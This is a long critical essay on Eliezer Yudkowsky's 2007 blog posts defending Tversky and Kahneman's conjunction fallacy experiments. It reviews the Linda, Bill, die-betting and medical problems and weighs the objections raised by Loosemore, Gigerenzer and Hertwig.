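# Yudkowsky's defence of the conjunction fallacy experiments

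## What did Yudkowsky defend, and how did he argue?

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a detailed claim as more likely than a less detailed claim it contains. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the fallacy, and their best-known demonstration of it, a short puzzle about a woman called Linda, has attracted objections ever since. In September 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also writes about human reasoning, defended their finding in two blog posts. He argued that the people in the experiments really had reasoned badly, and that readers who thought they had spotted an innocent explanation should first check whether anyone had tested it.

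### The Linda problem

A conjunction is a claim that two or more things are all true, such as "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". The conjunction rule puts a ceiling on how probable such a claim can be:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

If 5 of 100 women who all fit Linda's description work as bank tellers, anywhere from 0 to 5 of them may be feminist bank tellers. There cannot be 6, because every feminist bank teller is one of the 5 bank tellers. A woman picked at random from the 100 is therefore at most as likely to be a feminist bank teller as to be a bank teller, and the two chances are equal only if all 5 tellers are feminists. This holds even if 95 of the 100 women are feminists, and whether or not feminism and bank work tend to go together.

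Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda as a single woman of 31, outspoken and very bright, who had studied philosophy. As a student she cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice, and she took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked students to rank eight statements about her from most to least probable:

- She teaches in an elementary school.
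- She works in a bookstore and takes yoga classes.
- She is active in the feminist movement.
- She is a psychiatric social worker.
- She belongs to the League of Women Voters.
- She is a bank teller.
- She sells insurance.
- She is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

The key comparison is between "bank teller" (*teller*) and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" (*feminist teller*). Five of the other statements are fillers that make this comparison less conspicuous. Of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89% ranked feminist teller above teller. Training made little difference, as 90% of 53 graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course did the same, and so did 85% of 32 Stanford doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced ones.

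Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people answer an easier question. They judge how well "bank teller" fits the description of Linda and report that fit as a probability. Tversky and Kahneman call this fit representativeness, meaning how well a case matches a description, a stereotype or some other model. Representativeness usually goes along with frequency, since common things tend to be typical, but a less common trait can be more representative. In one group of students, 65% said that having more than four divorces was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic. In another group, 83% said that more actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often.

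Adding detail can also increase representativeness. Adding eyebrows to a schematic face makes it look more like another face with eyebrows, and making a bank teller a feminist makes her more like Linda. When 88 students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, 85% ranked "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". That order is reasonable for resemblance. The problem is that students who ranked the statements by probability produced almost the same order, and the average ranks on the two questions correlated at 0.98.

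Tversky and Kahneman tested the rule in two ways. In a within-subjects test, each person judges both teller and feminist teller, and anyone who judges feminist teller more probable commits the conjunction fallacy. In a between-subjects test, one group sees the conjunction and another sees its parts, so nobody compares the two. If the conjunction is still judged more probable, they call this a conjunction error. They expected errors between groups, but they thought people who saw both statements would notice that one contained the other and correct themselves. Instead, the untrained students ranked feminist teller as more probable than teller in both kinds of test, with average ranks of 3.3 and 4.4.

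A defence of the finding needs both designs, because each has a weakness that the other lacks. A person who sees both statements and ranks "feminist teller" as more probable than "teller" breaks a law of probability, but seeing the two together may change what "teller" seems to mean. Showing the statements to separate groups removes that contrast, but then no individual contradicts himself.

### The quarrel on SL4

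Yudkowsky had argued with a critic of the Linda problem well over a year before he wrote the posts. On 3 May 2006, a member of SL4, a mailing list about smarter-than-human AI and other far-reaching technology, asked him what he made of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, answered partly by pasting a section on the conjunction fallacy from a book chapter he had just written, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). The section and some deleted material he added to it already contained the Linda problem and two examples he used again in 2007.

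About two hours later Richard Loosemore, a list member who had studied human reasoning, replied with *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (Loosemore, 2006), pointing out that listeners routinely fill in what a question leaves unsaid. When "bank teller" appears next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", people naturally read the choice as one between a teller who is not a feminist and a teller who is. On this reading, the usual answer breaks no rule of probability. He wrote that someone who wanted the strict comparison would add that Linda might or might not be a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had tried nearly that wording in 1983.

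Loosemore saw that between-subjects tests were a problem for him, because a person who sees only one statement has nothing to contrast it with. Yudkowsky had quoted such a test. One group of students judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. A second group judged the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood, and gave higher probabilities. Loosemore suggested that the first group had never thought of earthquakes. That is quite likely true, but the first group's answers were still too low, because they left out a cause of floods. Yudkowsky himself had given much the same explanation, that an added detail can supply a cause when none comes to mind.

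Loosemore tentatively offered his reading as something to test, and added that somebody might already have done the experiment. Yudkowsky replied that this exclusive reading was an "old, old, old alternative hypothesis" that had long since been disconfirmed, and told him to read the literature.

The argument resumed on 25 August, when Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, quoted that earlier answer and Loosemore's complaint that it missed his point. Loosemore had by now tried one of the betting problems himself, a choice between sequences of coloured die rolls, and had picked the wrong sequence because he was attending to the proportions of the colours. Yudkowsky was plainly right to reply that this was judgement by representativeness, exactly as the textbooks describe it. The two men also disagreed less than their tone suggests. Loosemore thought the mental shortcuts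 behind such answers might be useful parts of a powerful mind, and Yudkowsky agreed that they often give useful results. On 26 August Loosemore reposted his May argument in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006).

One part of the August message is less convincing. Loosemore had listed several researchers on reasoning, including Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who he said disagreed with Yudkowsky's account. Yudkowsky looked up two of the people Loosemore had named, found no papers by them in the field of heuristics and biases (the study of mental shortcuts and the errors they produce), and concluded that Loosemore did not even know which field was under discussion. But where they published doesn't show whether they had a good objection.

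### The two posts

Neither post mentions Loosemore, though the second reads in places like a longer and more patient reply to him. Yudkowsky published the first, *Conjunction Fallacy*, on 19 September 2007. It opens with a description of Bill, who appeared alongside Linda in the original experiments. Bill is 34, intelligent but unimaginative and lifeless, and was good at mathematics and poor at the humanities. Yudkowsky asks readers to rank six statements about him before reading on (the original list had eight). Most people rank "accountant" first, "accountant who plays jazz" lower, and "plays jazz" lower still. The fallacy is ranking "accountant who plays jazz" above "plays jazz", as 92% of 94 untrained undergraduates did in Tversky and Kahneman's study. Ranking "accountant" above "accountant who plays jazz" is not a mistake.

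Yudkowsky explains the rule with 100,000 imagined people who fit Bill's description, then describes two more experiments. In the die-rolling game, played for real money, most students bet on a sequence that contained a shorter, and therefore more likely, one. At a forecasting conference in 1982, 115 professional analysts in two groups judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. The group whose version also included a Russian invasion of Poland gave higher estimates. Yudkowsky concludes that added detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable. He returns to the conversation about Kurzweil at the end of the post, asking whether the reader has a "favorite futurist" and how many details that person adds to each prediction. He pursued the question in a further post, "Burdensome Details".

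"Conjunction Controversy (Or, How They Nail It Down)" followed on 20 September. Yudkowsky wrote it for readers who suspect that the subjects merely misread the question. He begins with a mistaken example of the bias, the belief that Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to be an accountant. Most subjects ranked these two the other way round. The error doesn't weaken his argument, but anyone who starts with this post will get the finding wrong.

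In most of the post, Yudkowsky pairs a possible excuse with an experiment meant to rule it out, using problems about patients' symptoms, a Wimbledon final and a bet on Linda. He took these mainly from the 1983 paper and from a 2002 chapter by Kahneman and Shane Frederick. He also argues on his own account that even if people take "teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist, they should still rank it as more probable than "feminist teller", because most bank tellers are probably not active feminists, even those who demonstrated against nuclear power in college. The logic is sound, but it depends on a guess about what share of women like Linda are active feminists, for which he gives no figures.

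### Charity to scientists

Yudkowsky also makes a more general argument for being charitable to researchers. People who hear about a bias often want to be charitable to the subjects, so they look for a reading of the question that makes the answers sensible. But the researchers are not stupid either, he argues, and can think of alternative readings themselves. A blog post describes only one or two vivid experiments, and a decades-old result that people call "classic" probably has much more evidence behind it. He therefore advises readers who think of an alternative interpretation to ask which experiments distinguished it from the standard one, rather than announce what "really" happened.

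This is good advice for someone who has just met a famous result. Specialists have had years to think of an objection that occurs to a newcomer in a minute. In this case, Tversky and Kahneman raise the exclusive reading themselves and report a new experiment designed to test it. The question Yudkowsky recommends is better than the general appeal to charity because it gives the reader something definite to look for. If the reader looks and doesn't find it, the objection stands.

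He also says that he is not asking for faith. Readers should suspect that unseen evidence exists, without yet believing in it. Fans of his writing reread the posts in 2011, in a discussion titled *[SEQ RERUN] Conjunction Controversy (Or, How They Nail It Down)*. One of them still called this a potentially dangerous assumption, since whole fields had gone wrong for long periods because everyone supposed that someone else had checked. Another replied that the post only asks people to consider the possibility and then go and look, which is the fairer reading of the text.

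Even so, Yudkowsky does not always follow his own advice. He writes that the conjunction fallacy is probably the most questioned of all biases, infers that it must now be among the best replicated, and says the conventional interpretation is almost completely nailed down. But a hundred replications of the Linda problem would show only that people reliably rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", not why they do. Only experiments that distinguish between explanations can settle that, as his own question implies. Charity to scientists also helps little when they disagree with each other.

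The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer was one of the main critics of the Linda problem. Yudkowsky knew of the "fast and frugal" school of research associated with him, because he had mentioned it to Loosemore, yet the body of "Conjunction Controversy" does not name Gigerenzer. He comes up only in the comments, where a reader who had skimmed his book *Gut Feelings* remarked that people reach the correct answer when the question is worded differently. Yudkowsky replied that Gigerenzer's critiques were "widely considered to have been refuted by further experiments". The reply is identifiable as his because its author complains of growing frustration, and the reader then thanks "Eliezer" for the explanation and apologises for having frustrated him.

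He introduced the remark with "my understanding is", and he named no experiment that had refuted Gigerenzer. He then repeated evidence from 1983, about students who bet and doctors who judged symptoms, which predates Gigerenzer's 1996 exchange with Kahneman and Tversky. The specialists also had not reached the consensus he described. In *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001), researchers from opposing sides of the dispute ran experiments on the Linda problem together and reported that they still disagreed at the end.

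## Which other explanations did the original experiments rule out?

Most of the evidence in Yudkowsky's second post comes from the 1983 paper, in which Tversky and Kahneman kept changing the Linda problem, hoping to find a version that most people would get right. They called the later attempts "increasingly desperate manipulations". Several of these changes also test explanations in which the usual answer isn't a reasoning error, though some are much better tests than others.

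### The exclusive reading

The exclusive reading takes "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist. Yudkowsky's main answer to it is the between-subjects test, in which no student saw both statements. The 86 untrained students who took it still favoured "feminist bank teller", giving it an average rank of 3.3, compared with 4.4 for "bank teller", where a lower rank means more probable.

People who ranked "bank teller" in this test could still have treated it as an alternative to "feminist", though the contrast was weaker than in the full list. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) explained that they made the two lists by deleting either the conjunction or both of its parts from the original eight statements. One group therefore ranked feminist teller among five fillers, while the other ranked teller among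 the same five fillers plus "Linda is active in the feminist movement". Yudkowsky mentions the deletions without noticing that they left this contrast in place, and he says there were five statements, when one group ranked six and the other seven.

A less famous experiment in the 1983 paper provides its best evidence against the exclusive reading, in which "teller" means "teller who is not a feminist". Separate groups first rated a filler statement, that Linda is a psychiatric social worker, and then either that she is a teller or that she is a feminist teller. On a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely), the average was 3.3 for teller and 4.5 for feminist teller. The people who rated teller had seen no statement about feminism that could have prompted the exclusive reading. Yudkowsky does not use this experiment.

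Tversky and Kahneman also tried to rule out the exclusive reading in tests where each person saw both statements. They first asked 142 undergraduates whether teller or feminist teller was more likely, with no fillers, and 85% chose feminist teller. But asking whether something is more likely than a special case of it may have seemed so trivial that the students assumed the question meant something else. So they had 119 new students rate the likelihood of both statements from 1 to 9, which makes sense even when one statement is a special case of the other. Feminist teller averaged 5.6 and teller 3.5, and 82% of the students rated feminist teller higher. The rating task removed one reason for the exclusive reading, though the students still saw the two statements together.

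Tversky and Kahneman gave another 75 students a longer teller statement, which added the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Now 57% rated feminist teller higher and 16% rated it lower, which leaves about 27% who rated the two the same, as the conjunction rule allows. The fall from 82% to 57% suggests that some people had been relying on the exclusive reading, in which "teller" means a teller who is not a feminist. It may overstate their number, because the new wording also mentions feminism, which fits Linda's description. When a separate group rated the longer statement without seeing the others, it averaged 3.9, higher than plain teller, although the two mean the same thing. Still, more than half the students broke the rule even when the wording made the exclusive reading very hard to sustain. Yudkowsky omits this result too, though a sceptical reader would ask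 for it first.

Yudkowsky gives more space to an experiment in which 103 internists worked on problems such as the case of a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in her lung after an operation. They ranked six possible conditions by probability. One was partial paralysis, which is very untypical of such patients, and another was partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, which is typical. Across five such problems, between 73% and 100% of the doctors ranked the combination above the untypical symptom alone, with an average of 91%. The instructions asked how likely each condition was to be "among the conditions experienced by the patient", and reminded the doctors that she could have more than one.

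In the between-subjects version, each list contained either the untypical symptom or the pair, and never the typical symptom by itself, so it avoids the gap in the Linda lists. The average ranks were 2.8 for the pair and 4.3 for the single symptom. At the end, the experimenters asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken "symptom X" to mean the patient's only symptom or one among others, and 60 chose "one among others". These answers are weak evidence on their own, because the question was general and came afterwards, when people may not remember how they read a particular line, but they agree with all the other evidence.

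People who have merely misread a question usually say so when someone shows them the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 report describes interviews with 36 graduate students who had ranked the statements about Bill or Linda. More than two thirds said they had ranked the conjunction higher, explained this by some kind of resemblance, and agreed on reflection that they had been wrong. Only one claimed to have misinterpreted the question. The interviewers admitted that their questions might have nudged students towards the conjunction rule. A separate group of 24 doctors discussed their own errors together, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. None defended their answers.

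Yudkowsky's other reply, that teller should come first even on the exclusive reading because few tellers are active feminists, depends on two numbers. Suppose that 1 teller in 20 is an active feminist. Among 2,000 women who work as tellers there are then 100 feminists and 1,900 others. Suppose also that Linda's description fits 1 in 50 of the others, which makes 38 women. If a teller who fits the description is to be more likely a feminist than not, the description has to fit more than 38 of the 100 feminists. It must be over 19 times as common among feminist tellers as among the rest. In symbols, with D for the description, T for teller and F for feminist:

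P(T and F | D) / P(T and not F | D) = (1/19) × P(D | T and F) / P(D | T and not F)

The left side exceeds 1 only when the last fraction exceeds 19.

A few lines about philosophy and protest marches seem unlikely to fit feminist tellers 19 times as often as other tellers. But if 1 teller in 5 is an active feminist, the description need only fit them more than 4 times as often, which is quite believable. A course handout from the summer school ESSLLI (2016) makes the point more cautiously, saying that the exclusive reading would excuse people only to some extent, because they would still need to be doing something like neglecting the base rate (here, how few tellers are feminists). But neglecting the base rate does not break the conjunction rule, so this reply can establish at most that people made a different mistake from the one Yudkowsky says they made.

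### The word "and"

In everyday speech, "and" does not always mean what it means in logic. Someone might read "A and B" as "A or B", or as "A if B", and on either reading they could correctly judge the statement more probable than one of its parts.

Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a tennis problem. In October 1980, they asked 93 people recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon to imagine that Björn Borg, who had won his fifth Wimbledon title that summer, would reach the final again in 1981. The participants ranked four outcomes by likelihood, and 72% ranked Borg losing the first set but winning the match above Borg losing the first set. Losing a set and then winning the match fits a great champion better than losing a set does.

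To find out how people understood the outcomes, the experimenters gave another 56 students, at Stanford, made-up match results written as strings of wins and losses by set. In LWWLW, for example, Borg loses the first and fourth sets and wins the other three. The students marked which of the four outcomes each string was consistent with. Almost without exception, they counted "lose the first set but win the match" as true only when both parts were true. They also counted "lose the first set" as true whether or not Borg won the match, so they did not take it to mean that he lost the match too.

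The 56 people who marked the strings were not the 93 who ranked the outcomes, though Yudkowsky writes as if they were and praises the experiment for testing directly what the subjects took each statement to mean. Marking strings also invites more care over wording than ranking outcomes does. The check is therefore less direct than a reader of the post would think. It is still a good one, because there is no obvious reason why people in Oregon should have understood a plain sentence about tennis differently from students at Stanford.

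The tennis problem also rules out an explanation that the post does not discuss. When asked how probable it is that Linda is a teller given her description, people might instead judge how probable the description would be if she were a teller. A feminist teller is more likely to fit the description than a teller picked at random, so the usual answer would be correct for that question. The same swap makes no sense in the tennis problem, because nobody would judge Borg's chance of reaching the final from how the final turned out.

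Two other results suggest that people were not misreading "and". When the experimenters dropped the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked "feminist bank teller" below both "feminist" and "bank teller". People who took "and" to mean "or" would have ranked it above both, with or without a description. (This result doesn't rule out that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", since most women of 31 are not active feminists and such a teller would be more likely than a feminist one.) The second result is evidence against people reading "and" as "if". In a problem about a health survey, many students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Those who made this error put the first group at 45% on average. When a new group estimated what share of the men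 over 55 had had a heart attack, the average was 59%. If the first students had been answering that question, the two averages should have been about equal.

### The word "probable"

A bet guards against the possibility that people understand the statements but misunderstand what it means to rank them by probability. Anyone who wants the money has a reason to pick the likelier event, whatever they think "probable" means.

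In the bet that Yudkowsky describes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, the die has four green faces and two red ones, and the experimenter rolls it 20 times. Players choose a sequence and win $25 if it turns up anywhere in the run:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

Sequence 2 is sequence 1 with a G in front. Whenever GRGRRR turns up, its last five rolls are RGRRR, so anyone who bet on sequence 1 also wins. But RGRRR can appear without a G before it, either after a red or at the start of the run. At any given point in the run, the chance of RGRRR is 2/3 × (1/3)⁴, or about 0.8%. The extra green multiplies this by 2/3, giving about 0.5% for sequence 2. Yet sequence 2 has a larger share of greens and looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it, as did 62% of those who played for imaginary money.

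As Yudkowsky says, a misunderstanding of "probability" can't explain this result. Neither can a misunderstanding of "and", since the bet doesn't contain the word. But the mistake may be shallower than the one about Linda. Informal interviews showed that few players had noticed that one sequence contained the other. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students an argument for each of the two sequences, 76% endorsed the correct argument. When they did the same with Linda, 65% of 58 students preferred the bad argument, that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller because she resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller.

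The Linda bet is weaker evidence. Sixty students read her description and said which statement they would bet on if they could win $10, and 56% chose feminist teller, against 85% in the plain choice between the two. Yudkowsky reports the drop and points out that 56% is still more than half, but with only 60 students, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 43% to 69%. The drop has at least two possible explanations. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that a bet makes people think about when each side pays out, which helps some of them see that teller wins whenever feminist teller does. Alternatively, some of the 85% may not have been trying to judge probability. The bet addresses that problem, but since both statements were on the page, a student could still have read "bank teller" as meaning a teller who is not a feminist.

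An experiment with words, which Yudkowsky does not mention, avoids all of these problems. One group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would find in four pages of a novel, and another group estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 for the first group and 4.7 for the second, even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Each participant saw only one of the questions, and neither question involved judging a probability or interpreting an "and". However, the experiment is not evidence about representativeness, because people are misled here by how easily "-ing" words come to mind.

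### Fit and judged probability

Yudkowsky calls the correlation between the average ranks for fit and for probability the "ultimate proof". In the 1983 paper, this correlation was 0.98 for Linda, 0.96 for Bill and more than 0.95 for each of the five medical problems. Yudkowsky's post gives 0.99 for Linda, from the 2002 chapter by Kahneman and Frederick. Kahneman (2018) repeats that figure in his Nobel lecture and reports that 85% of people ranked feminist teller above teller for fit and 89% did so for probability. Those percentages are identical to the ones for the 1983 undergraduates, so the 0.99 is probably the old result recalculated rather than a new confirmation.

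A correlation this high is less surprising than it seems, because averaging over many people smooths out their individual differences. Also, most of the eight statements are not in dispute. Linda may really be more likely to be a social worker than to sell insurance, in which case fit and probability should agree.

An older study that Kahneman describes in the same lecture is stronger evidence, because resemblance and probability should have produced different rankings. Participants read about Tom W., a graduate student whose description resembled students in the less popular fields. Resemblance correlated at −0.65 with the estimated size of the fields, and the experimenters told participants that the description came from unreliable tests taken at school. A sensible guess would therefore have leaned towards the large fields, but participants' probability rankings still followed resemblance,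 with a correlation of 0.97.

Yudkowsky concedes that a correlation near 1 proves nothing by itself, but he thinks any rival account would need a complicated story to explain it. A very simple rival account is that people take "probable" to mean something like "fitting", in which case the two groups are answering the same question and should give the same answers. Kahneman thinks it highly unlikely that educated people's concept of probability coincides exactly with similarity. In his view, they understand the question but answer an easier one without noticing, and change their minds if they do notice. The correlation is consistent with both accounts. The die bet and the doctors' dismay are better evidence for Kahneman's, because they are what one would expect if people had failed at the task they meant to do.

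In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman also tested a more mechanical explanation, that people average the two probabilities. The average for a likely trait and an unlikely one would be higher than the probability of the unlikely one, but never higher than both. They asked 96 students about a runner called Peter, whose best time for the mile that season was 4:06. 48% thought he was more likely to run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish in under 4 minutes than they thought either event was by itself. Averaging can't produce that result, but a fast second half would explain a fast mile.

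### What the post leaves out

Yudkowsky picks his examples to show how stubborn the error is. His first post reports that 83% of Stanford doctoral students with advanced training in statistics got the Bill problem wrong, which suggests that training hardly helps. Those students were ranking eight statements. In the paper that result comes from, 64 social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the likelihood of just two statements, teller and feminist teller, on a scale from 1 to 9. Only 36% rated feminist teller higher, compared with 82% of untrained students on the same task. Training evidently did not change the impression the description made, but it helped most of the students see which statement had to be more likely when they had only two to compare.

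Changing the questions in the health survey changed the answers even of people without any training. Tversky and Kahneman first asked what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. They then asked students to estimate how many of 100 men fell into each group. In other versions, students also estimated how many men were over 55 before estimating how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack.

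| What students estimated | Share who broke the rule | Number of students |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% | 147 |
| Percentages, with the share over 55 first | 31% | 159 |
| Men out of 100 | 25% | 117 |
| Men out of 100, with the number over 55 first | 11% | 360 |

People estimate the same quantities in all four versions, and none of the versions teaches them statistics. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that counting leads people to picture a group of men, where it is easy to see that the men who are over 55 and have had a heart attack are among the men who have had one. They got similar results with several other problems of this type. They also remarked that nothing they had tried on the Linda problem worked nearly as well, including the arguments, the bet and the "whether or not" wording. They did not report what happens when people count women like Linda.

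Neither post mentions any of this. The omission matters because Yudkowsky was writing for people who suspected that the wording caused the error, and the same paper contains clear evidence that a change of wording can remove most of it in at least one problem. The remaining errors are still failures of reasoning. If a small hint is enough to get the right answer, then, as Kahneman describes it, people have the rule available and fail to use it. He also acknowledges that the error is less robust when people compare the two statements directly. But Tversky and Kahneman argued, reasonably, that a doctor or a juror normally sees one story without the simpler version beside it, so tests on separate groups may be closer to ordinary life.

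Tversky and Kahneman also said that they had designed their problems to produce conjunction errors, and they warned that the results are not an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. They saw these errors as the extreme symptom of a wider tendency to overrate the probability of whatever fits, which may be much more common than the errors themselves. Yudkowsky doesn't mention the warning, so a reader who sees error rates of 92% for Bill and 91% for the doctors could easily suppose that people go wrong about nine times in ten whenever they judge a detailed claim.

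## Did the objections of Gigerenzer and Hertwig hold up?

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleague Ralph Hertwig accept that most people rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", but they dispute that these people are reasoning badly. Anyone reading the Linda problem first has to work out what the experimenter means by "probable". Gigerenzer and Hertwig think most people do this intelligently and arrive at a meaning that the conjunction rule doesn't cover.

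### The meaning of "probable"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" can also mean plausible, credible or believable. A story in which Linda takes a job at a bank and stays active in politics may be more believable than one in which she simply takes the job, because it fits what we know about her. Someone who ranks the statements by how believable they sound does not break any law of probability.

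They also explain why people might choose such a meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker's remarks to be relevant. The experimenter describes Linda at length, but nobody needs the description to see that she is at least as likely to be a bank teller as a feminist bank teller. A cooperative listener therefore looks for a reading on which the description matters. The argument is weaker for the original list of eight statements, because the description helps people rank most of them. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that relevance comes in degrees, and that the mathematical reading still leaves much of what the experimenter said unused.

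To find out what people took "probability" to mean, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained the problem to an imaginary participant whose German was too weak to understand the word. They produced 39 paraphrases, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer classed only 7 of them (18%) as mathematical, a category that included frequency, percentage and certainty. Of the 15 students who broke the rule, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase.

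The paraphrases are weaker support than they seem. The most common one was "possibility", and if it is possible that Linda is a feminist bank teller, it is possible that she is a bank teller. Someone explaining "probability" to a person with little German would also naturally use an easier word without meaning anything different. Hertwig and Gigerenzer further argue that few of the paraphrases mentioned similarity, as they should have if people were judging representativeness. But Tversky and Kahneman claim that people understand the question and answer an easier one without noticing. Such people would have no reason to say that "probable" means "similar".

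A second experiment, with 90 students in Salzburg, is more persuasive. Some of the students rated how typical Linda was of each group before they ranked the statements by probability. Hertwig and Gigerenzer expected this to reduce violations of the conjunction rule, because the typicality question would already have made use of Linda's description, and a second question with the same answers would be pointless. Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud.

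Kahneman's account could explain the drop too, since rating typicality first makes people aware of a judgement they might otherwise mistake for probability. The reasons the students gave aloud are also less impressive than the 27%. Of the 16 who ranked feminist teller last after rating typicality, only 5 mentioned that feminist tellers are a subset of tellers, while 7 had the mistaken reason that nobody could be both.

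If "probable" means something like "believable, given this description", rankings by probability and by fit should be almost the same. Hertwig and Gigerenzer would therefore predict the near-perfect correlation that Yudkowsky calls the "ultimate proof". They cite a 1990 experiment in which Ranald Macdonald and Kenneth Gilhooly asked one group to rank the eight statements by probability and another to rank them by believability. The average rank for feminist was 2.0 for probability and 1.9 for believability, compared with 4.6 and 4.8 for feminist teller, and 5.9 and 5.7 for teller. Kahneman could reply that people judge believability by fit as well, so these figures don't settle the matter either.

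### Bets and clearer wording

Bets separate the two views better because they don't depend on the word "probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer count the lower error rate in the 1983 bet on Linda as evidence for their view, and they may well be right about some of the drop. The die game, in which most players bet on GRGRRR although it contains RGRRR, is harder for them to explain. Following Macdonald, they suggest that players were betting on the number of greens and reds and ignoring the order. GRGRRR would then be the better bet, because four reds and two greens in six rolls have a probability of 8.2%, against 4.1% for four reds and one green in five. But most students accepted the argument for RGRRR when they saw it, which they should not have done if they thought the order didn't matter.

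Later experiments tried to block several misreadings at once. *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) combined bets with unambiguous conjunctions and found that betting did not make the fallacy less frequent. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson also discouraged the exclusive reading. They reminded people that the bet on the conjunction paid only if both events happened, but many still valued that bet too highly.

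Another way to stop people from reading "A" as "A and not B" is to list "A and not B" as a separate option, since the two options would then mean the same thing. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson did this in *The conjunction fallacy* (2004), and also checked whether people took an "and" statement to imply both of its parts. In a later review of this work, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* (2020), Katya Tentori concludes that misreadings somewhat inflated the original error rates, but that with careful wording and a suitable scenario the fallacy can still easily affect more than half of judgements.

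In 2008 Hertwig and two colleagues again argued that the usual answers could reflect reasonable interpretations of "and". Tentori and Crupi (2012) ran two new experiments using the Hertwig team's procedure for checking how people read the word, and got results that contradicted the team's.

These experiments are the best evidence against the claim that people merely misunderstand the question. Three of them came out before Yudkowsky told a commenter that further experiments had refuted Gigerenzer's critiques, so he could have cited them.

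### Single events

Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, makes a more philosophical objection. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events, such as tosses of a coin. Linda is one woman, who either works in a bank or doesn't, so on this view there are no probabilities for the conjunction rule to compare. Gigerenzer objects to psychologists using a disputed view of probability to mark other people's answers wrong, though he doesn't ask everyone to accept these statisticians' view.

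The mistake doesn't depend on any theory of probability. Bonini and colleagues note that a bet on "teller" wins whenever a bet on "feminist teller" does, so it can't be worth less at the same stakes. A statistician who refuses to assign Linda a probability should still prefer the bet on "teller".

Gigerenzer also gives an example in which a sensible person seems to break the rule. Asked whether a patient on the verge of death is more likely to die within a week or within a year, people may say "within a week" because they take "within a year" to exclude the first week. This exclusive reading shows that experimenters must check how people understand the options, but the rule still holds for the options as the experimenters meant them.

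### Counting women like Linda

Tversky and Kahneman had found in 1983 that asking how many men in a health survey fit each description removed most of the errors. Hertwig and Gigerenzer applied the same method to the Linda problem. They described 200 women who shared Linda's history and asked how many were bank tellers, how many were active feminists and how many were both. None of 20 students broke the conjunction rule. When they repeated the experiment, 3 of 23 did.

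Tversky and Kahneman argued that a question about 100 people helps us picture one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the wording mattered more, because "how many" can hardly mean "how plausible". To test this, they asked "how many" without giving the size of the group, and only 4 of 25 students broke the rule. They then restored the group size of 200 women, said that Linda was chosen from them at random, and asked for probabilities. This time 16 of 24 broke the rule.

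Other researchers got less consistent results. Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*, mentioned 100 women like Linda in every version of the problem. In their first experiment, 57% of people who gave frequencies broke the rule, as did 56% of those who gave percentage probabilities. In their second, where people wrote each frequency as "__ out of __", 33% of the frequency group broke the rule, compared with 71% of the probability group. Asking for frequencies often helps a great deal, but it does not always bring the error rate close to zero.

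In these experiments each person answered all the questions and could compare the answers. Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer in 1996 with a test in which separate groups estimated the number of bank tellers or the number of "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group's average was higher, so asking for frequencies had not removed the conjunction error when each group saw only one question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found something similar when they repeated the 1983 questions about seven-letter words. Among people who saw only one question, the median estimate was 300 words in 2,000 for the "-ing" ending and 50 for "n" in sixth place. Of 31 people who saw both questions, only 8 gave the "-ing" words the higher number.

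Gigerenzer and Hertwig don't think a difference between groups shows that anyone is inconsistent. Hertwig calls designs that compare groups "strange animals", and he has a point. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum found that one group rated the number 9 as larger than another group rated 221, presumably because 9 seems big for a single-digit number and 221 seems small for a three-digit one. But a rating scale can mean different things to different people, while 20 women out of 100 is the same quantity for everybody. If one group's average estimate for feminist bank tellers is higher than another's for bank tellers, at least one of the averages must be wrong.

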